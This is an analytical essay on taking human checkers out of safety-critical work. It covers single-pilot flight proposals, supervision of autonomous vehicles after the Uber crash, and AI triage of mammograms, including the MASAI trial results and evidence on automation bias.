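From 1984 the FAA granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations, business jets certified for two pilots. It did so to give operators more flexibility and lower costs, not strictly because of new automation. The agency reasoned at the time that no data specifically showed a loss of safety.

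The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended the practice in September 2026. The agency had found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of simulator, and examiners who falsified records. It withdrew or refused to extend the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers in one category. A review of 18 years of accidents also found that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of similar Citations certified for one pilot.

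Both groups in that comparison had a single pilot, but one group's cockpits were designed for one person and the other's for two. The comparison therefore does not measure what a second pilot adds. The result fits the lesson of the flight engineer, that removing a person is safer when the design has already taken over that person's work. But the FAA divided accidents by the number of aircraft instead of by hours flown, so the difference would vanish if owners of the older jets flew them twice as much.

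Industry groups dispute the data and have asked for a pause. In October, FAA head Bryan Bedford said that extra training and aircraft modifications deserved consideration, provided they achieved "an equivalent level of safety", but he gave no timetable (Ryan (2026), *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*).

### The European proposal for the cruise

European rules require two pilots on every jet airliner. On long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth so the pilots can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum crew operations*, in which a crew of two would take turns flying alone for part of the cruise while the other pilot slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace institutes to study whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

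Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, set out how it would work:

1. Before the rest begins, the pilots review the aircraft, the route ahead and what to do if something goes wrong.
2. One pilot leaves to sleep. The autopilot stays on, and the other pilot flies, navigates and handles the radio.
3. If a serious fault or a difficult decision arises, the pilot on duty ends the rest early and wakes the other.
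4. The woken pilot waits for the grogginess to pass, gets a briefing, and then returns to duty.

The whole period could last about 150 minutes. The sleeping pilot still has a duty much like that of a driver in a Level 3 car, but the rules allow the pilot to sleep. The pilot also needs far longer to take over, and a colleague has to cope in the meantime.

Europe already permits a milder version of the proposal. During *controlled rest*, one pilot may nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, with 20 minutes afterwards to recover. The proposal should therefore be compared with a cockpit in which one pilot is sometimes asleep. Many pilots who answered a survey for the project said that they had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so. Manufacturers argue that present automation is good enough for long periods of cruise with one pilot, and that planned rest could be combined with new equipment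 to monitor the pilot on duty and reduce the workload.

### Nine crews in Munich

The researchers tested the idea in two simulators. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment, in which nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. A first officer usually flew alone while the captain waited elsewhere in the building. When the first officer called, a researcher brought the captain back within about two minutes. To represent recovery from sleep, the captain then had to observe without acting or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

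In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill off the coast of Portugal, lost consciousness, seemed to improve, and then had a heart attack. Most of the pilots coped easily with the workload, but they differed on when to call for help. Four called after the first or second message from the cabin, while five waited for the fourth, when they had no choice but to land early. Several said it would be harder to wake a captain on a real flight, because it might prove unnecessary.

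In the second scenario, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. Three of the nine pilots rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 out of 10. One accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because a second alarm sounded.

In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot on duty chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain, and in four of those the crew later corrected the choice. A cross-check is meant to catch such errors, but in a real emergency the correction might come too late. One pilot chose Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed it. The returning captain initially made the same mistake and asked for directions to Lisbon.

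The captains found it hard to sit and observe. Five in the medical scenario and six in the hydraulic one broke the 15-minute rule, for example by calculating landing performance or joining the decision. Helping early did no harm in this experiment because the captains had not been asleep. But the rule exists to stop people with impaired judgment from acting in an emergency, when they most want to act. Some pilots proposed that the woken pilot should judge when to resume duty, but people assess their own grogginess poorly, according to the final report.

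No crew flew the same scenarios with both pilots present throughout, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes a normal crew would have made. The researchers intended it to identify hazards, not to estimate how often they occur.

### Five crews at dawn

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the smaller experiment, in which pilots actually slept. Five crews took part in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany. They arrived at 3 a.m. after less than four hours' sleep. From 6:30, the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the other seat, wearing electrodes that recorded brain activity.

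Two crews completed the full 150-minute rest. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The first two crews faced the same fire 40 minutes after the rest ended.

*Sleep inertia* is the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking, and it can last up to 35 minutes. The woken first officers with usable recordings had slept for 38 minutes on average and been awake for only four when the fire began. Yet the crews took the urgent steps at almost the same speed as the rested ones:

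| Average time from the start of the fire | Rest completed (2 crews) | Rest interrupted (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the engine's fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Releasing the first extinguisher | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Clearing the fire warning | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

Much of the gap in the last row comes from one crew that needed 11 minutes, and clearing the warning is not urgent. The more serious result is that one of the three woken pilots did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could.

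The pilot who stays awake may be a greater danger than the one who sleeps. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Both captains who flew the full period said they were bored, and one suggested that a tired, bored pilot might cause more trouble in an emergency than a colleague who had just woken up. Some pilots also moved about less and called the cabin crew less often to avoid disturbing the sleeper. The conditions probably exaggerated their fatigue, because they had got up in the middle of the night and could not have coffee or food. On the other hand, an engine fire makes people alert, so a fault that developed quietly might have revealed more sleep inertia in the pilot who had just woken.

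With five crews, the experiment could have missed all but the largest differences. The researchers had planned for ten crews, each experiencing both conditions, but could not recruit enough pilots.

### What equipment would have to replace

The final report treats the second pilot as a set of functions, and asks whether anything else could perform each one equally well.

One of the second pilot's jobs is to notice when the other pilot is unwell. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice subtle incapacitation, with an average of 90 seconds. No single instrument yet detects all the signs that a person in the next seat would, such as sweating, confused speech or odd use of the controls. Heart and brain sensors might help, but researchers expected pilots to reject anything so intrusive. A cabin crew member could look in every 15 minutes, though cargo flights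 often have no cabin crew. Since a pilot might collapse at any point between visits, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long as with a co-pilot.

Cross-checking is even harder to replace, and the researchers found no adequate substitute. Software can compare a planned action with a predictable rule, but some decisions in an emergency are unpredictable. People who check their own work tend to repeat the reasoning that caused their mistake.

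Some problems have little to do with automation. Healthy pilots go slightly more than two hours between toilet breaks, and the rest period lasts two and a half hours. A pilot who cannot wait has to leave the controls to someone who may still be groggy. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, so the sleeping pilot must wake, understand the situation and put on a mask within that time.

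Rutten and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that nobody could currently demonstrate equal safety. Gilbert reports in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that EASA stressed this applied to present cockpit designs. EASA thinks a "smart cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness may have a future, but wants the new technology proven first in flights with two pilots.

The researchers did not find that one pilot would be dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the planned systems, so nobody could test those systems. Unlike in the Citation case, supporters of the change had to supply the evidence. The FAA allowed single-pilot flights in 1984 because no data showed harm, whereas the European researchers withheld approval in 2025 because no data showed equal safety. EASA's approach of installing the replacement system while the second pilot is still there would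 also let regulators see how the system performs under the old duty to watch, a comparison they usually lack.

### Pilots and manufacturers

Pilots' unions reject the proposal. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign by ALPA and IFALPA to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck of every passenger aircraft. "One pilot means no backup," said Sara Nelson, who chairs the ITF's aviation section, in the federation's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The ITF accuses manufacturers of presenting cost-cutting as progress.

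ALPA's opposition alone is weak evidence, because unions have jobs to protect and ALPA also fought to keep the flight engineer. It also cites better evidence, research in which crews of two kept to the flight path better than reduced or single crews. Flight Safety Foundation describes one such experiment, in which 36 pilots used an FAA-operated Boeing 737-800 simulator. It tested pilots alone as well as crews in which one member rested. But the experiment used a present-day cockpit, and a manufacturer could fairly reply that nobody proposes to leave one pilot in an unmodified 737.

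The European researchers also found little financial benefit as long as limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same. Airlines would gain more if planned rest allowed two pilots to fly routes that now need three or four. But pilots in Munich pointed out that waking a colleague early on such a flight might cut short the rest that the flight legally depended on and force the plane to land before reaching its destination. The pilot on duty would then have a strong reason not to ask for help.

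### The crash in Tempe

Uber made a similar staffing cut in its test cars with much less study. Until the autumn of 2017, two employees rode in each car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other mainly recorded how the system performed. Uber then assigned the recording to the person behind the wheel and removed the second employee.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone until about a second before the impact.

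The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in November 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision but failed to predict her path because it kept changing its classification of her. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Once the system registered an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, by design, to prevent needless stops. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, to prevent interference between the two.

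The board assigned responsibility at several levels:

- The probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because of distraction by the phone.
- Uber contributed through poor assessment of risk, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which the board traced to an inadequate safety culture.
- Herzberg contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
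- Arizona contributed by overseeing automated vehicle tests too loosely.

The board's statement of the cause did not list the removal of the second employee separately, and nobody can know whether that person would have prevented the crash. A passenger busy with a laptop might have missed Herzberg too, but could still have helped by keeping Vasquez's attention on the road. Vasquez had looked away for about a third of the time the car was moving, which a colleague in the next seat would almost certainly have noticed. Few people would watch a television show on their phone in front of a co-worker while they were supposed to be driving.

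A camera filmed Uber's operators, which was cheaper than putting a second employee in each car, but managers seldom looked at the recordings. When the company resumed testing on public roads that December, it put two employees back in each car and began monitoring them in real time. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### One supervisor for many cars

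A company that runs driverless taxis moves the remaining human to a control room, where one person can serve a whole fleet. A *remote driver* steers the car from a distance. *Remote assistance* is more limited. The car keeps driving itself and sends requests for advice to a person, such as whether it may cross a solid line to pass a parked truck.

Germany wrote this role into law in 2021. Every car that drives without anyone ready to take over must have a *technical supervisor*, a natural person who can switch off the automated driving. The car can propose unusual maneuvers but needs the supervisor's approval to make them. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously but must respond when the car asks for help. If the supervisor does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. The statute sets no maximum number of cars per supervisor.

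Some companies have disclosed how many driverless cars they have for each remote assistant. In 2023 Cruise, then owned by General Motors, said that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars received remote help 2 to 4% of the time. If each car needed help 3% of the time, 20 cars would keep one assistant busy for 60% of a shift. Waymo, Google's sister company, told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any moment for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. At that ratio, assistants would be busy 60% of the time if each car needed help only 1.4% of the time.

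Averages of this kind assume that cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a person. So many cars sent requests at once that answers came late, and cars stood still in the streets. In the break-even formula, *f* jumped for the whole fleet, and *m* also rose because the assistants were busy helping other cars. A ratio that works on an ordinary day can therefore fail when many cars need help at once.

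A supervisor's distance from the vehicle also matters. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, misclassified the type of collision, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. An employee on board would very probably have known that she was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

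### Taking the monitor out of the car

Companies usually keep an employee in the car until they judge the system ready to operate without one. Waymo opened a service without on-board monitors to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without one.

Waymo has published the most evidence of safety after the monitors left. Kusano and colleagues at the company reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. That is a strong argument for the service as a whole, but it compares the cars with ordinary drivers rather than with the same cars carrying a monitor, so it does not show how many crashes the monitors would have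 prevented.

An earlier Waymo paper comes close to answering that question. Schwall and colleagues examined about 6.1 million miles in and around Phoenix in 2019, nearly all with a trained operator on board, plus a small number of fully driverless miles. The cars had 18 collisions or other contacts. The researchers then simulated each operator takeover as if the operator had done nothing, and counted 29 more simulated contacts. Most of the 47 were minor, and other road users' mistakes played a part in nearly all of them.

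On those figures, the operators prevented about 62% of the contacts, so the system would have needed to have about 62% fewer contacts on its own before the operators could be removed without raising the total. The simulations may have misjudged how other drivers would react, and trained operators on planned shifts are more attentive than most car owners. But any company that still has someone in the car can use the same method to log each intervention, simulate what would have happened without it, and estimate what the watcher contributes before deciding to do without one. Tesla has asked the American regulator to keep its descriptions of robotaxi crashes confidential, which makes it hard for anyone outside the company to make the same estimate for its monitors.

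## Letting the machine choose which medical cases people check

Waymo's researchers estimated what safety operators contributed across all of the company's driving. Hospitals can go further and have people check only the cases where they are likely to find something. Under *selective review*, a machine decides which cases get full human review, reduced review or none. The main challenge to the erosion argument is a Swedish randomized trial of selective review in more than 100,000 women, in which the doctors who did much less checking found more cancers.

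### Two readers for every mammogram

European countries regularly invite women for mammograms, X-ray images that can show breast cancer before anyone can feel it. Two radiologists usually read each image independently. If they disagree, or both see something suspicious, the image generally goes to a consensus discussion about whether to call the woman back for more tests, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

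Each reading takes up to three minutes, according to *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026), a presentation by the head of the program in Denmark's capital region. Danish screening finds cancer in only six or seven of every 1,000 women, so radiologists spend nearly all this time on healthy women. The cancers they are looking for are rarer than the signal in Mackworth's clock test.

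Radiologists miss some cancers even when two of them read the same mammogram. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Some of these tumors are new, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30% of them on the earlier image.

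### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either double reading or selective review. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, describe how selective review worked:

1. Software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score.
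2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9. Two read those that scored 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn these marks on only after reading the image themselves.
4. They then cleared the woman, recalled her or referred the case to a consensus meeting. Their instructions were to recall anyone in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

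Sixteen radiologists took part, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

Hiding the marks at first made radiologists form their own opinion, but showing the score was meant to influence it. Hernström and colleagues wanted to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists slower to suspect cancer in low-scoring images and quicker to suspect it in high-scoring ones. They were trying to use the influence of a machine's opinion, which most researchers treat as a hazard.

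Radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened under selective review than under double reading (338 cancers against 262). False alarms hardly changed, at 772 and 765. The radiologists often overruled the software, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women in the riskiest group. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 they recalled.

### Where the saved readings came from

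Double reading took 109,692 readings and selective review took 61,248. The difference is 48,444, or 44.2%. Other counts from the trial show where it arose, if each consensus meeting counts as two readings:

| | Double reading | Selective review |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Second reading | 52,872 | 3,800 that scored 10, and 368 that the software failed to score |
| Consensus meetings | 2 × 1,958 = 3,916 | 2 × 2,023 = 4,046 |
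| Sum | 109,660 | 61,257 |

The sums are within 32 of the published totals. Almost all of the saving comes from skipping the second reading of about 49,000 lower-scoring examinations. Radiologists may read these faster than average, so they may have saved less than 44% of their time.

### Why non-inferior does not mean better

Finding more cancers is not always good, because some tumors would never have caused symptoms. Interval cancers are a better test, since they are the ones that screening failed to find in time. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published these final results:

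| | Double reading | Selective review |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers that screening found) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to call selective review *non-inferior* if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than under double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, a ratio of 0.88, but with only 175 interval cancers, chance could have shifted that ratio considerably. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Selective review passed because 1.18 is just below the limit of 1.20. To show that it was better than double reading, the researchers would have needed the whole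 interval to lie below 1.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the same uncertainty in absolute terms. For every 100,000 women, selective review might prevent 70 interval cancers or add 28. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports that the researchers acknowledged the trial was not designed to show superiority. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless carried the subtitle "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial but has not been shown to hold more widely.

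The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all screening-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 with selective review and 262 of 355 with double reading. Selective review found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumors, so most of the other 65 probably have undetected counterparts in the double-reading group. Some of those counterparts will turn up at the next screening, which would mean that selective review found such cancers earlier. Others might never cause trouble, and finding cancers like these exposes women to treatment they do not need.

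The types of tumor found are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and detections of the lowest-grade tumors confined to the milk ducts, which are among the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. Later screening rounds should show how much of the increase in detection was useful.

### The comparison that MASAI left out

MASAI removed the second reader for most images and also gave the remaining reader the software's score and marks. No group in the trial had both the software and two readers for every image, which is the missing cell in the first section's table of four situations. The software's help could therefore have hidden a loss from removing a reader.

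*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers Germany's breast screening program, which requires two independent radiologists. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a research review. But the radiologists could choose when to use the software, so the two groups of images may have differed.

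Hernström and colleagues also cite a Spanish study in which adding AI to double reading raised cancer detection on ordinary mammograms from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000. They considered the increase similar to MASAI's among women of the same age. If AI finds about as many extra cancers with one reader as with two, the second reader contributed little on low-scoring images. This conclusion is tentative because the Spanish researchers compared their results with those of women screened earlier, and the two countries recall women at very different rates.

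MASAI also does not show what happens when nobody reads the images, because a radiologist read every one. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". All but two of the radiologists had more than five years' experience. The trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and covered one round of screening.

One round of screening may be too short to reveal complacency. Detection was 20% higher than under double reading among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more. If they are right, growing trust helped raise detection, but in the driving studies it also preceded inattention.

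### Selective review in routine practice

Denmark's capital region began using selective review in routine screening in November 2021. One radiologist read the examinations that the AI scored at 5 or below, and two read the rest. The program raised the limit to 7 in May 2022. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened before the change with 58,246 screened after it in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*. Readings fell by 33.5%. Cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women, and the share of women recalled fell from 3.09% to 2.46%.

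The study did not use random assignment, so something else may have caused these changes. The typical gap between screenings lengthened from 845 to 993 days, which gave tumors almost five more months to grow. Vejborg therefore compared women with similar gaps. Among those who waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, detection still rose from 6.4 to 9.6 per 1,000, so the longer gap does not seem to explain the whole improvement.

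A more serious limitation is that the researchers could be sure of only 180 days of follow-up for every woman, which RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* notes is too short to count missed cancers. In February 2026, more than four years after the program relaxed its rule, Vejborg still listed interval cancers as the next thing to study. The program made the change long before anyone could know whether more women were leaving screening with an undetected cancer.

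British evidence comes from modeling. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* estimates that one version of selective review would have cut reading by 44% and missed one cancer that double reading found, while a more cautious version would have cut reading by 37% and missed none. A program can choose how much risk to take by moving the cut-off, and Denmark moved its cut-off within six months.

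### When a cancer lands in the low-risk pile

Suppose a woman has a visible cancer, but the software gives her mammogram a low score of 3. Two radiologists would have looked at it under double reading, with no particular expectation, but only one does under selective review, and that radiologist may already know that the software rated her as low risk.

The one radiologist who still reads a low-risk examination does sometimes find a cancer. By the end of 2022, Danish radiologists had read 53,438 of these examinations, recalled 215 women and found 14 cancers. Vejborg reports that all 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. The radiologist has those earlier images, but the software does not use them. The remaining reader therefore catches errors that the software cannot avoid, and is more useful than a second checker who misses everything the first one misses.

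Readers catch one such cancer for every 3,800 readings, which is about 190 hours of work at three minutes each. The program could instead use those hours to examine women it has recalled. Vejborg estimates that one diagnostic examination takes as long as 30 to 50 readings.

The Danish figures leave out cancers the single reader missed. A Norwegian study gives a better idea of what a low-risk group contains, because two radiologists had read every image in it. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* treated the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations as normal. That group held 107 of the 5,977 cancers the radiologists had found, or 1.8%. Both radiologists had rated 12 of the 107 above 2 on a five-point scale of suspicion, so at least a few were fairly visible.

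The pile also held 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, or 34.5%. Two radiologists had already cleared those women, so double reading had not helped them either.

By this estimate, leaving the pile unread would lose 1.8% of the cancers that double reading finds. A program would still find more cancers overall if the software raised detection in the other images by more than that, and MASAI's overall increase was 29%. However, the women who benefit would be different from those whose cancers are missed, and a higher total can hide a type of cancer that the software regularly scores too low. In MASAI, selective review found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 under double reading. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no tendency to score these tumors low. But if such a tendency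 existed, nearly every woman with that cancer would lose her second reader.

Software updates also change which cases people check. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that Norwegian screening had found, and a newer version to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. This update improved the sorting, but screening programs have to check every update because a cut-off that was safe for one version may not be safe for the next.

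### How a normal result changes what radiologists see

Researchers have measured how much a machine's output influences radiologists by deliberately giving them wrong answers or by using images that the machine had misjudged. In a 2004 experiment with mammograms, an older detection program had failed to mark some cancers. In those cases, 21% of the readers who used the program reported cancer, compared with 46% of readers who worked without it.

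*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes that experiment and reports a new one. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. In three sessions they were also given results that they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written these results themselves and labeled four of the cancers "normal". Radiologists missed these four cancers 2.7% of the time without the supposed AI results and between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time with them.

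The radiologists missed the fewest of the four mislabeled cancers when the supposed AI drew boxes around suspicious areas, even though those four had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left more for the unmarked ones. The session with boxes also came last, so practice may have helped. All these percentages are rough because they come from five radiologists and four images.

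Experience seems to partly protect people from following a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment from 2023, 27 radiologists read 10 mammograms with correct suggestions from a supposed AI, then 40 more in which some suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. In a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false warnings strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not change how often very experienced readers called a scan unremarkable. A hospital with junior staff therefore cannot assume it will match MASAI's results.

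Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a real AI system and 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists read the mammograms without AI, and again with it at least six weeks later. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed before. They also cleared many more healthy women (specificity rose from 67% to 86%) and spent 13 seconds on an examination instead of 21. They most often changed a reading from suspicious to normal where the signs of cancer were subtle.

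Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists had sensed that the list was full of cancers and become unusually suspicious, until the AI moved them back toward the standards of ordinary screening. In a low-risk pile, knowing that cancer is rare should make radiologists less suspicious, so they will want stronger evidence before reporting anything. Signal detection theory distinguishes this growing caution from a loss of sensitivity.

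Even a real bias can do little harm, because the low-risk examinations contain so few cancers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 53,438 Danish low-risk examinations contained 20 visible cancers, and that seeing a low score made radiologists miss 30% of them instead of 10%. They would miss cancers in four more women, which is less than one per 10,000. By comparison, detection in the whole program rose by 12 per 10,000. The program could measure the actual miss rate by slipping images of known cancers into the low-risk list and counting how many the radiologists report.

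### Mammograms with no human reader

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, examined the next step, in which nobody reads the low-risk images. Under its AI strategy, examinations that scored 7 or less counted as normal, and two radiologists read the others with the software's help. The trial covered 31,301 women. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that it cut reading by 63.6%. Its results can be set beside those of programs that kept a human reader:

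| | Readers for low scores | Fewer readings | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2 | None from triage | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.8% → 3.7% |
| Sweden (MASAI) | 1 | 44.2% | 5.0 → 6.4 | 1.9% → 2.1% |
| Denmark | 1 | 33.5% | 7.0 → 8.2 | 3.1% → 2.5% |
| Córdoba | 0 | 63.6% | 6.3 → 7.3 | 4.8% → 5.5% |

Detection rose in every row, regardless of how the low-scoring images were handled. The software's help with suspicious images probably matters more for detection than the number of people reading the rest.

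Two radiologists also read every examination in Córdoba in the usual way, so no woman depended on the software alone. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. (The detection rates imply a smaller gap, of about 30 cancers.) Only one of the two standard readers had spotted each of 10 of those 11 cancers, so a single human reader might have missed several of them too. The increase in recalls is a drawback, since most recalled women do not have cancer.

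ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use. The Danish program had also simulated leaving low-risk images unread by radiologists. In records from 114,421 women, that strategy, which also recalled the highest-scoring women automatically, had a sensitivity of 69.7%, against 70.8% for double reading, and produced a quarter fewer false positives. Having the software read every image alone, set to match the radiologists' sensitivity, would have raised false positives from 2,107 to 5,825. When the program introduced the software, it still kept one reader for low-risk images. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, also concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not yet as a replacement for the radiologist.

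### Cervical smears filed unread

American laboratories have been allowed to leave some cervical smears unchecked by a person since the 1990s. A cervical smear is a slide of cells that a technician searches under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a machine called AutoPap to screen these slides first and set aside up to 25% as needing no human review.

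The safeguard was selective review of the remaining slides. Laboratories already had to recheck at least 10% of the slides that technicians had called normal. AutoPap ranked the slides by risk, so laboratories could recheck those most likely to contain an error instead of a mostly random sample.

Britain later tested such machines on about 73,000 samples in the MAVARIC trial, which Henry Kitchener and colleagues published in 2011. Reading with a machine's help was 8% less sensitive than ordinary reading for precancerous changes serious enough to treat. Yet the pile that AutoPap's successor set aside as needing no human review was very reliable, and among routine samples it would have contained fewer than 1% of those changes. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from the slides that people looked at. The machine directed them to a few areas of each slide, and they searched the whole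 slide only if they saw something wrong there. Kitchener and colleagues advised against adopting the technology, although the part that removed people entirely had performed well.

### Eye and chest images

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A primary care clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software gives a result that no clinician has to interpret. The authorization covers adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it specifies the camera. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result. Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, and the others repeat the test in a year, which gives a second chance to catch the disease because it develops slowly.

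In the trial behind the authorization, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 patients. The software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest. It missed about one case in eight, which would be poor for a careful specialist, but many people with diabetes never see a specialist. In a later American trial, 164 patients aged 8 to 21 received either the automated test at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred. If adults attended at the same rates, the software would find about 87 of every 100 cases, while a specialist who never made a mistake would find 22. The later trial measured attendance and did not follow patients' eyesight.

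Chest X-rays are a harder case, because they can show dozens of diseases and a radiologist would normally read them anyway. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports on X-rays without a radiologist when its confidence that they are normal is high. A radiologist reads the rest. The company recommends that hospitals first run ChestLink on old images, then under supervision, and only then let it report alone. Europe's aviation regulator similarly prefers to have new cockpit technology proven while both pilots are still there.

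In 2023, Louis Plesner and colleagues tested a commercial system of this kind on X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images, while the original radiologists' reports had mentioned an abnormality in 72.3%. Some of that gap may reflect old or harmless findings that a busy radiologist would leave out. Flagging so many abnormal images meant also flagging most normal ones, so the system could have reported only 28% of the normal images, or 7.8% of the total, without a radiologist. The study estimated what would have happened if the system had been used this way, and did not follow patients whose X-rays went unread.

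### Prescription renewals in Utah

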